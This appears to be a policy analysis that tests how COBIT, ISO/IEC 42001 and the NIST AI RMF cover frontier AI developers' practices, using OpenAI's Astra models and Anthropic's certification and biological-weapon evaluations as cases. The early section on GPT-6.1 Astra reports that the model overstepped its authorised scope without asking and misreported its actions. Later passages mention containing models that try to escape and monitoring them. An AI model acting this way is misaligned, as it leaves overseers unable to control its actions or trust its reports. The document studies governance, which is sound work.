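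OpenAI's public account gives much less detail about who decided. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may depart from the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September mention none of these people or bodies. The posts describe the evidence in some detail, but they use "we" throughout and don't identify who weighed it or whether anyone objected.

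### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. The model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and did not always disclose its actions accurately.

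According to Mint, OpenAI faced a trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which customers want from an agent that works for hours alone, but a persistent agent may also exceed its limits. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because of how it behaved, and none of these accounts gives a capability threshold as the reason. The company had released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards even though that model had crossed the Critical threshold.

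OpenAI introduced its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry and, for the first time with a public model, High for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of new AI). Neither outlet reports how the new model did on the two evaluations where GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly, so it is unclear from their accounts whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard for release.

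### Matching the steps to COBIT objectives

**Gathering evidence** comes closest to APO12, Managed Risk, under which managers continually identify and assess technology risks and bring them within limits that executives have set. OpenAI's cyber tests easily fit this objective, and so would a workshop where managers score each risk from one to five. COBIT covers this step in name, but APO12 does not require anyone to draw out a system's hidden abilities or replace a benchmark that the system may already have seen. It also does not require a company to tighten security while a danger is still unconfirmed, as OpenAI did in August.

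EDM01, on the governance framework, is the text relevant to the **advisory group**. As reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, it calls for decision-making models, authority levels and a definition of the information that decision-makers need. A company could meet all of these requirements by authorizing one product manager to release a model on the basis of a one-page summary. EDM01 covers the Safety Advisory Group only nominally, because it does not require a separate group to review the evidence before the decision.

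COBIT 2019 covers the executive decision better. It requires a company to settle who has authority to decide. BAI07, on accepting and introducing changes, requires acceptance tests before a system goes live, and BAI06, Managed IT Changes, requires someone to assess and authorise changes to a running service, such as a new model in ChatGPT. Together, these provisions require a decision by an authorised person who has seen test results, which is what OpenAI's process is meant to deliver. COBIT therefore covers this step in substance, although the company writes the acceptance criteria itself.

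COBIT covers **board oversight** in substance, and it calls for more than OpenAI has shown in public. EDM03 calls for assurance that actual risk stays within the board's appetite and for continual examination of whether that appetite is appropriate. An auditor who applied EDM03 to the Astra release would want to see a written limit, the report that compared Astra with it, and a record that the board or its committee considered both. The reduced ability to monitor Astra would be a good item to trace, because OpenAI knew about it and released the model anyway. Someone must have accepted that risk, and EDM03 gives the auditor grounds to ask whether the board had agreed to risks of that kind.

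**Staged access** has a weaker match, since two COBIT objectives cover it only in name. BAI07 allows a company to run a new system as a pilot before full release, and OpenAI's first few days with a limited set of organisations look much like one. But a pilot serves to find faults before everyone depends on the system, whereas OpenAI limits who can use the model for advanced cyber work because the capability works. DSS05, on security services, includes control over user access, but its purpose is to protect the company's own systems and information.

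The **refusal to release** GPT-6.1 Astra is the outcome BAI07 calls for when a system fails its acceptance tests. COBIT therefore covers the refusal in substance, provided that staying in scope and reporting honestly were among the criteria before the tests began. If OpenAI set those criteria only after seeing the results, the refusal rested on someone's judgement, and a different executive might have released the model. The press accounts don't establish when the criteria were set. COBIT's own examples also suggest other grounds for stopping. The *Design Guide* lists the failure to terminate failing projects as a risk, and the reasons it gives are exploding costs, delays, growing scope and changed business priorities.

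MEA04, Managed Assurance, applies to all six steps. It calls for a company to plan and carry out independent reviews of how it meets its own requirements and the law. The outside testing that OpenAI promised in August is similar, but government agencies and safety organisations were to test the model's capabilities, not the decision to release it. An assurance review would check, for example, that the advisory group had received the unfavourable results as well as the favourable ones. OpenAI's posts on the Astra release do not report such a review.

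### Whose risk COBIT counts

Critics could object that this comparison matches procedures without considering what they are for. Under COBIT, a company weighs risk against its own goals and appetite for risk, but the worst harm from a model like Astra would fall on outsiders, such as a hospital whose systems an attacker shuts down.

The texts give this objection considerable support. EDM03 refers to "risk to enterprise value". None of COBIT's 13 enterprise goals is about public safety, and the one on risk is "managed business risk", which ISACA classes as financial. ISACA's *Employing COBIT 2019 for Enterprise Governance Strategy* cites two basic goals for IT governance, delivering value to the business and reducing technology risk. An ISACA article describes the framework's focus as the information that a company receives, processes, stores and disseminates. How people outside the company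 use a model's abilities is at best marginal to that focus.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model creates a 1% chance of an attack that would cost hospitals and utilities $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $500 million through damages and lost business. Delaying the release by a month would remove the danger but cost the developer $50 million in sales.

- Expected loss to the developer: 1% × $500 million = $5 million
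- Expected loss to everyone: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

A board that counts only the company's own losses will release the model now, since $5 million is less than $50 million, while a board that counts everyone's losses will wait. The first board would also wait only if the developer would bear more than $5 billion of the damage, which is half the total.

COBIT's defenders can reasonably reply that the framework defines governance as starting from stakeholders' needs. EDM01 calls for a company to identify its stakeholders continually and document their requirements, and the *Design Guide* names customers, users and citizens as the most important beneficiaries of good governance. COBIT could also cover harm to outsiders through the law, because compliance with external laws and regulations is one of its 13 enterprise goals and has its own objective, MEA03. Compliance with internal policies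 is another enterprise goal. OpenAI's board could adopt the Preparedness Framework as its statement of risk appetite, and severe harm to outsiders would then count in every decision under EDM03.

The reply shows that a developer that already takes harm to outsiders seriously can use COBIT to organise its decisions, but not that COBIT requires such concern. The *Design Guide* calls citizens "indirect stakeholders" and leaves their interests to the board members, executives and other professionals who run the system. In the example, these people stand to gain $50 million from an early release. The legal route is firmer, but it only goes as far as the law does, and the company can rewrite its internal policy. A developer unconcerned about outsiders could therefore follow the framework faithfully and still release the model in the example.

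### COBIT and the five practices

The objection is weaker for the **protection of model weights**, where the company's interest and the public's largely coincide. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI encrypts the model's checkpoints, the copies saved during training, and restricts access to them. APO13 and DSS05 require a company to protect its information, and a frontier developer's weights are among its most valuable assets. COBIT covers this practice in substance, although a developer may accept a level of security that would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

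COBIT 2019 covers containment less well. For Astra, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. BAI07 also calls for a secure test environment, but chiefly so that tests resemble real operation, and it does not address software that tries to escape.

For **incident reporting**, DSS02 is mainly about restoring normal service after an incident. EDM05 includes oversight of mandatory reporting, so COBIT covers reports to a government in substance where the law requires them. It covers a near miss only in name if no law requires reporting it.

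| Practice | Nearest COBIT objectives | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | APO12, BAI07 | In name |
| Release decisions | EDM01, EDM03, BAI06, BAI07 | In substance for who decides and for testing first; in name for limits on harm to outsiders |
| Containment | BAI07, DSS05 | In name |
| Protection of model weights | APO13, DSS05 | In substance, at a strength the company chooses |
| Incident reporting | DSS02, EDM05, MEA03 | In substance where a law requires the report; otherwise in name |

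## ISO/IEC 42001 and Anthropic's certificate

Unlike COBIT, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that auditors can certify a company against, and several frontier developers advertise their certificates. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 and rewrote its main safety policy thirteen months later, so its case is a good test of how much the standard requires.

### The management cycle

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 fill clauses 4 to 10, all of which are mandatory, as Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, points out. They follow a cycle known as plan-do-check-act, which ISO also uses in its quality and security standards:

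- *Plan* (clauses 4 to 7): the company decides what its management system covers and whose expectations it will address. Senior managers issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff plan how to assess risks, set objectives and get the training and resources they need.
- *Do* (clause 8): staff carry out the risk and impact assessments and operate the controls.
- *Check* (clause 9): the company measures its results, audits itself and puts the findings before senior managers.
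- *Act* (clause 10): the company corrects failures and improves the system.

Suppose a developer's procedures forbid staff to use a new model inside the company until it has passed a safety test. An internal auditor compares the list of models in use with the test records and finds one that nobody tested. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a failure and preventing its recurrence. In addition to running the missing test, the developer would have to find out how the model came into use untested and prevent that from happening again.

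ISO/IEC 42001 omits specific guidance on management processes by design and leaves companies to draw on other standards and their own experience. A three-person start-up and a company that trains frontier models can therefore use the same text. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the standard unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

### Risk assessment and impact assessment

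A company starts the risk assessment by setting criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Staff then identify what could help or hinder the company's AI objectives, and estimate each one's likelihood and its consequences for the company, individuals and society. They compare the results with the criteria and decide which risks to treat first. Cyberday's *ISO 42001 6.1.2 AI risk assessment*, a compliance vendor's guide, adds that the method must give repeatable results. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

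Since the company sets these criteria itself, the same estimate can lead to opposite decisions. For example, two developers might both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that criminals will use their model to shut down a hospital. If one accepts such risks up to 1 in 10,000 and the other up to 1 in 100, only the first has to reduce the risk. Both conform to the standard if they wrote down their criteria in advance and applied them consistently.

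The AI system impact assessment is separate and, according to Schellman, focuses on groups of individuals and wider society rather than on the company. Schellman notes that the standard is less prescriptive about how to conduct it. Schellman's example is StackAware, which uses OpenAI's speech-to-text service. StackAware's risk assessment included concerns about political bias, copyright infringement and model collapse, in which models lose quality because they learn from other models' output. These concerns are sensible for a firm that buys AI, but a developer of frontier models would need a very different list, which the standard doesn't supply.

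The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 closes part of a gap in COBIT, which mostly covers risk to the enterprise. A developer that expects a model to endanger hospitals must record that harm, even if only the hospitals would suffer it, and consider it in its risk assessment. But the standard does not require the developer to withhold the model, however severe the recorded harm.

### The 38 controls

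Annex A of the standard lists 38 reference controls in nine groups:

| Group | Controls | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Policies related to AI | 3 | Writing an AI policy, aligning it with other policies, reviewing it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles; a way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and people |
| Assessing impacts | 4 | Effects on individuals, groups and society |
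| AI system life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring, logs |
| Data for AI systems | 5 | Acquisition, quality, origin, preparation |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, reports of harm, incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Responsible use; keeping to the intended use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Shared responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

Four of these controls come closest to the practices of frontier developers. The verification and validation control (A.6.2.4) requires a company to define and document how it tests an AI system and to set criteria for using those tests. It doesn't require anyone to remove the model's safeguards before testing or to look for unintended abilities.

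For deployment (A.6.2.5), the developer must document a plan and make sure the system meets the appropriate requirements before release. This is more demanding than a general instruction to test, because releasing a model that hadn't met the requirements would breach the control. However, the developer decides which requirements are appropriate.

The control on operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) requires the company to define what a running system needs, including performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Monitoring for dangerous use or attempts to escape human control would fit here, but so would a dashboard that shows response times.

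The control on communicating incidents (A.8.4) requires the company to have a documented plan for informing the system's users of incidents. The company must also provide a channel for outsiders to report harm. Neither provision requires a developer to warn its competitors about a near miss, though such a warning may matter most if their models share the same weakness.

### The Statement of Applicability

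A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It decides which controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and adds its own where necessary. It records the controls it applies, and its reasons for leaving others out, in a Statement of Applicability. A developer could exclude the control on communicating incidents, for example, but it would have to write down why, and an auditor could reject a weak reason.

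The certificate refers to a particular version of this statement. For example, the *Certificate of Registration* (2025) that the certification body A-LIGN issued to Automation Anywhere, a software company, cites version 1.2, dated 4 June 2025. The certificate applies only within its defined scope, so a customer needs the certificate, the scope and the statement to know what the auditor looked at. Some vendors make this fairly easy. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001* page, for buyers of its AI voice agents, offers a mapping of the company's processes to each of the 38 controls.

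For a frontier developer, the statement would show whether the company's added controls include dangerous-capability tests or protection of model weights. These additions could matter more than anything in Annex A, because a company can use them to bring its own safety policy into the audit.

### What Anthropic's certificate shows

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system. Anthropic called the certification independent validation that it had implemented a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed secure and ethical development, rigorous testing and monitoring, transparency, and established oversight as key elements. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* similarly presents the company's certifications as independent validation of its "risk frameworks".

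The first part of this claim matches what the standard requires. The standard requires defined tests but does not specify how demanding they must be, so "rigorous" goes beyond its requirements. Anthropic also described the testing as a way to verify that systems "behave as intended", whereas a capability evaluation looks for what a model can do for someone with other intentions. In the announcement, Anthropic mentions its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as existing work that the certification builds on, but does not claim that Schellman assessed the policy.

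The announcement also doesn't give the certificate's scope, and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate itself. An Anthropic help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials the company maintains. This suggests that the scope includes commercial products, but it doesn't prove that consumer products are excluded or show whether training and internal use of unreleased models are covered.

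The scope of a management system determines who counts as "top management" under the standard, as well as which products are covered. If the system covers only part of a company, the term means the people who run that part. An auditor of a system limited to commercial services could therefore accept approvals from the head of that business, even though the chief executive might be the one who decides whether to train or release a model.

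The certificate appears to be current. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry that was created or renewed on 21 October 2025 and was still listed in December 2026. The certificate would expire around January 2028 if it has the usual three-year term. According to Schellman's *ISO business policy*, anyone can check a client's status in the firm's directory, which is better evidence than a badge or a registry entry.

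### Other developers' certificates

CEPA, a think tank, names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and notes that the large technology companies obtained theirs for parts of their AI operations. Microsoft says its certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for running models in the cloud. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models. A certificate for Google Cloud would not necessarily cover Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

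OpenAI's public pages are inconsistent about whether it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. On its *Security & privacy* page, OpenAI shows an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge and describes an AI management system that covers its consumer and business products and models, in its role as both producer and provider of AI. A certificate with that scope would be broader than Microsoft's and would include OpenAI's work as a developer. But OpenAI writes that it maintains "certifications" for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, and only a "management system" for ISO/IEC 42001.

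The public text of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards for which OpenAI's products are certified, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The portal also lists a document called "ISO SoA", presumably a Statement of Applicability, without identifying the standard, so it does not establish whether the products are certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The table for business products in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, has columns only for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27701 and ISO/IEC 27001.

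Outside trackers disagree as well. EFROS's *OpenAI ChatGPT* (2026) reports no ISO/IEC 42001 attestation as of May 2026, while StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026) marks the certification as verified on 10 June. Both cite OpenAI's trust portal. OpenAI may have obtained a certificate between those dates, but StackPosture's entry deserves some caution because the site had to remove another company's link from it. Given the badge, OpenAI probably holds a certificate, but this remains unresolved because its pages don't name a certification body or give an issue date.

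### Could the February 2026 policy change breach the standard?

In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the policy was part of the certified management system, and Anthropic documented and approved the change properly, could Schellman have failed the company for it?

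An auditor would have to name a requirement that Anthropic had not fulfilled, because that is how the standard defines a nonconformity. The auditor would probably look first at the risk criteria. Under the old policy, inadequate safeguards were a sufficient reason to stop, but under the new one the decision also depends on competitors. The standard requires companies to set and use risk criteria, but it doesn't forbid loosening them or considering competition. Clause 4.1 requires a company to consider the external circumstances that affect its management system, and a rival's progress could reasonably count as one.

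The rules on change give the auditor more to check. A company has to plan changes to its management system, and it has to repeat its risk and impact assessments when significant changes are proposed. An auditor could ask Anthropic for assessments that compared development with and without the pledge, and for a record of who accepted the additional risk. If managers had approved the policy before staff wrote the assessments, the auditor could record a nonconformity. But Anthropic could correct it by fixing the procedure for future changes, without restoring the pledge.

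Someone might argue that a weaker policy violates the duty of continual improvement. The trouble is that the standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which a company carries out planned activities and achieves planned results. Consider a developer that plans ten safeguards and delivers eight:

- Before the revision: 8 ÷ 10 = 80% of the plan achieved
- After the developer deletes the two missing safeguards from the plan: 8 ÷ 8 = 100%

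The company is no safer, but by this definition its system has become more effective. An auditor could still question whether the smaller plan was adequate for the company's risks, but would again judge this largely by criteria the company had set.

The best argument for a breach relies on the standard's broad definition of a requirement, which includes expectations that are "generally implied" by custom or common practice. Customers and governments had known about the pause pledge since 2023, and some may have relied on it. The definition of an interested party is equally broad and includes anyone who could be affected by a company's decisions. But clause 4.2 lets the company decide which of these parties' requirements its management system will address. A company that openly abandons a pledge can also deny that the pledge is still its custom. The argument would be much stronger if a contract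 or a law had obliged Anthropic to keep the pause pledge.

So a properly documented and approved change of this kind would probably not breach ISO/IEC 42001. If Anthropic had instead kept the pledge in its procedures and then broken it, an auditor could have failed the company. The certificate can therefore help enforce a pledge for as long as the company chooses to leave it in its procedures.

The registry still listed the certificate nine months after the change, but this adds little evidence either way because a listing doesn't show whether Schellman had examined the new policy. With annual audits counted from January 2025, the first regular audit after the change may not have been due until around January 2027.

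### What the standard adds to a voluntary policy

ISO/IEC 42001 still requires senior managers to assign responsibilities, staff to keep records, and internal auditors to check whether people follow the procedures. An outside auditor then checks the whole arrangement. By contrast, a frontier safety framework is a company's own promise, and the company can publish one without assigning anyone to carry it out.

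These duties are especially useful for release decisions, since a developer may not disclose who made the decision, as with GPT-6 Astra. An auditor applying ISO/IEC 42001 to a release could ask for the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk, the criteria that applied on that date, and the test results the manager saw. Someone outside the company would then see these records, although the public would not.

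Records also make it harder for a developer to hide from the auditor that it has lowered a target. Even when the developer's public account of a revision is incomplete, as Zhu often found, its management system should hold the old version, the new version and the approval. But the standard doesn't require the developer to publish a comparison, so a customer who sees only the certificate would not learn of the change.

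There is a reasonable case for leaving the targets open, since a capability threshold written into ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 might well have been obsolete by the next review. CEPA quotes Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, who argues that rigid rules cannot easily keep pace with AI, while standards helped his company structure its risk management. Synthesia buys such certificates, but his point about speed is sound.

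However, a standard can be demanding without fixing a threshold. It could require an independent review before a company relaxes a criterion for severe harm, or public notice when it does. Either rule would still make sense after the models changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calls for prescriptive standards and suggests that insurers consider which standards a policyholder has been audited against. An insurer that gave credit for ISO/IEC 42001 would be rewarding orderly management, and would still have to find out how much risk the managers had agreed to accept.

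### Coverage of the five practices

The ratings below assume that the practice falls within the certificate's scope and that the developer has not excluded the relevant control. They do not account for rules the developer has added to its own management system, which could raise any rating to coverage in test.

Containment and the protection of model weights match the standard's controls least closely. The control on intended use requires a company to use an AI system in line with its documentation, which governs the people using the system but does not stop a model from exceeding its permissions. For weights, the company must document its data, tools and computing resources, but the standard has no control specifically against theft and leaves most security measures to ISO/IEC 27001.

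| Practice | Nearest clauses and controls | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Impact assessment (6.1.4); verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | In name |
| Release decisions | Risk treatment (6.1.3); deployment (A.6.2.5) | In test for approving risks and meeting the company's own requirements before release; in name for limits on severe harm |
| Containment | Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6); intended use (A.9.4) | In name |
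| Protection of model weights | Resources for AI systems (A.4) | In name |
| Incident reporting | Communication of incidents (A.8.4) | In test for having a plan to inform users; in name for near misses and warnings to other developers |

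## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and a test for dangerous capabilities

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define how it tests an AI system but lets the company decide how demanding the tests should be. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers measurement in more detail, devoting 22 of its 72 subcategories to it, so it should be the most likely of the five frameworks to cover capability evaluations. Anthropic's chemical and biological evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, are a recent case to check it against.

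### The four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. It divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories, which are the outcomes an organisation should reach.

- *Govern* (19 subcategories): the organisation sets its policies, responsibilities and working culture.
- *Map* (18): staff establish what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
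- *Measure* (22): staff test the system, track its risks and check whether their methods work.
- *Manage* (13): managers decide which risks to act on, whether to go ahead and how to respond when something goes wrong.

Suppose a bank builds a chatbot for mortgage customers. Under Map, staff note that it might quote a wrong interest rate. Under Measure, they count how often it does so in a thousand test conversations, and under Manage, someone decides whether the errors are rare enough to launch. Under Govern, the bank should already have chosen who makes that decision.

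NIST intends the voluntary framework for organisations of every size and sector and lets them choose their own methods. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework, but Dhiman notes that the framework remains in force and is widely adopted.

NIST also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as being valid and reliable, safe, secure, explainable, and fair. Most describe how well a system serves the people it is meant for. Only safety clearly covers help with weapons, because a model can be accurate, secure, and explainable and still give someone that help.

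### When to stop

The framework's strongest language on severe harm is in its introductory part, in a passage on prioritising risks. According to this passage, if a system's risks reach an unacceptable level, development and deployment should stop in a safe manner until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring and the presence of catastrophic risks.

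This guidance goes further than many developers' policies because it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. Anthropic, a developer known for its caution, has included such an exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy since February 2026, so the voluntary guidance is stricter than that policy on this point.

The passage has less force in practice because NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so the developer decides what is unacceptable and when it has managed a risk sufficiently. The passage is also not one of the 72 subcategories, so a compliance team that works through them one by one, or relies on a crosswalk built from them, will miss it.

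Under Manage 1.1, a developer should determine whether a system achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives, and decide whether to proceed. A model that could help someone build a weapon may achieve all of its purposes and objectives, so the first part gives no reason to hold it back. A decision to proceed always satisfies the wording of the second part.

NIST has been revising the framework. In June 2026, its main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), carried a notice of the revision, and in August NIST still described the new version as in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these subjects concerns weapons, so removing only those references would leave both passages intact, though NIST could make other changes.

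### Two profiles

A profile adapts the framework to a specific technology, sector or use. NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a companion to the framework. It covers twelve risk areas that are unique to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse, and Dhiman notes that its 200-plus suggested actions map to the framework's four functions. The areas include data privacy, intellectual property and confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false. Another area is easier access to dangerous information or design capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

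The actions under Govern 1.3 add the most for a frontier developer. NIST suggests that a developer write a test plan and a response policy before it develops a highly capable model, and use them to check periodically for capabilities related to these weapons or to cyberattacks. It also suggests setting minimum thresholds for approving deployment and planning how to halt development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk. These suggestions outline much of what a frontier safety framework contains, but NIST does not specify how high the thresholds should be.

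The profile's account of the danger is dated. In 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine with planning a biological attack. Two years later, Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training.

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity publishes a separate profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many uses. The center released it in November 2023 and followed with version 1.1 in January 2025. The profile picks out the subcategories that deserve priority for such models and explains how to apply them:

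- Under Map 1.5, a developer should set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks.
- Under Map 5.1, it should find out whether a model could lead to severe or catastrophic impacts, including through misuse.
- Under Measure 1.1, it should use red teams, testers who deliberately attack or misuse a model, to look for dangerous capabilities.

The Berkeley profile recommends taking these steps before each decision under Manage 1.1, including decisions to begin a major stage of development. This is probably its most valuable addition for frontier developers, because it brings test results into the decision. NIST's own wording allows a company to run good tests and then decide on other grounds.

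### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it defines in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has no safeguards and shows the underlying abilities, while Fable 5.1 is the protected version for general use.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the CB-2 threshold among the recent changes to the company's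 policy, so anyone comparing results over time needs to check which definition applied.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's evaluations, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

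### What the tests measured

Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, so its conclusion depends on the earlier evaluations of Mythos 5.1. The results below are from those evaluations, which Anthropic reported three weeks before it released Opus 5.5.

Specialists in chemical and biological defence worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0. None of the experts rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist.

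In a defensive exercise run by the Frontier Design Group, five biologists with doctorates worked on separate teams with experts in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic shared the organisers' view that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although the specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed details the model had missed.

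This result seems to conflict with the negative finding on CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists. But the generalists were trained biologists, and the exercise tested a plan on paper. CB-2 requires the model to replace specialists throughout a project, including in checking whether a design works. Anthropic based its conclusion on recurring failures: the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, overstated what its plans could achieve, and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to notice.

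Anthropic also ran five automated evaluations. Three covered skills relevant to known biological weapons, and two covered biological prediction and design tasks relevant to novel ones. In one of those two, it compared the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the US labour market for machine learning in biology.

### The outside check

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators that tested the model before release. Frontier Design is presumably the group behind the crop exercise, so it may have worked on biology again.

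METR (2026) assessed a different risk, whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, using five tasks over ten business days. It worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR also says it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its work is useful evidence about AI research, but it is not evidence for the finding on CB-2. A reader who sees "tested by external evaluators" in an announcement could easily assume that METR's work supports that finding too.

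### Matching the test to the framework

The evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Map 1.1 calls for an understanding of a system's purposes, users and possible impacts, and Map 5.1 calls for estimates of each impact's likelihood and size. A developer could satisfy both by considering only its ordinary customers, so the AI RMF alone covers this step in name. The Generative AI Profile covers it in substance because it identifies these weapons as a risk and suggests testing for them. The distinction between novices and well-resourced teams is Anthropic's own.

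Next, testers try to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation). For much of the work on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and gave it web search and research tools. Measure 1.1 calls for approaches and metrics for the most significant risks, and both profiles recommend red teaming. However, the framework and its profiles cover elicitation only nominally, because a tester who asks the public version ten blunt questions and records ten refusals has also done some red teaming.

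The framework fits scoring much better and covers it in substance. Measure 2.1 calls for documenting test sets, metrics and tools, and Measure 1.3 calls for involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. Anthropic's published scale and expert panel match these subcategories. Measure 2.13, which covers whether the testing methods are effective, would also give a reviewer grounds to ask about the chemists' judgments. If two experts compare the model to a knowledgeable colleague and a third finds nothing useful in it, the panel may be too small to support a firm conclusion.

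Map 1.5 calls for documented risk tolerances, and Measure 2.6 calls for evidence that the remaining risk stays within them. The framework therefore covers, in substance, comparing a model's risk with a threshold that the developer chooses. It is less useful for comparing one model with another. Anthropic judged that Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, did not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Mythos 5. The company had described its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5.1 then showed modest gains over Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1.

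If each new model scored 10% higher than the last, no single step would look alarming, but five releases would raise the score by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Anthropic partly guards against this by checking whether the disqualifying weaknesses are still there, which tests the model against the threshold itself.

The last step is to judge uncertain results. Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so as a precaution it treats its recent models as having passed. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but restricted access to some research biology capabilities anyway. The framework covers recording such doubts in substance, because Measure 1.1 calls for documenting risks that an organisation cannot measure and Measure 3.2 calls for ways to track risks that are hard to assess. It covers the caution only in name, because no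 subcategory determines whether an unclear result counts as dangerous or safe.

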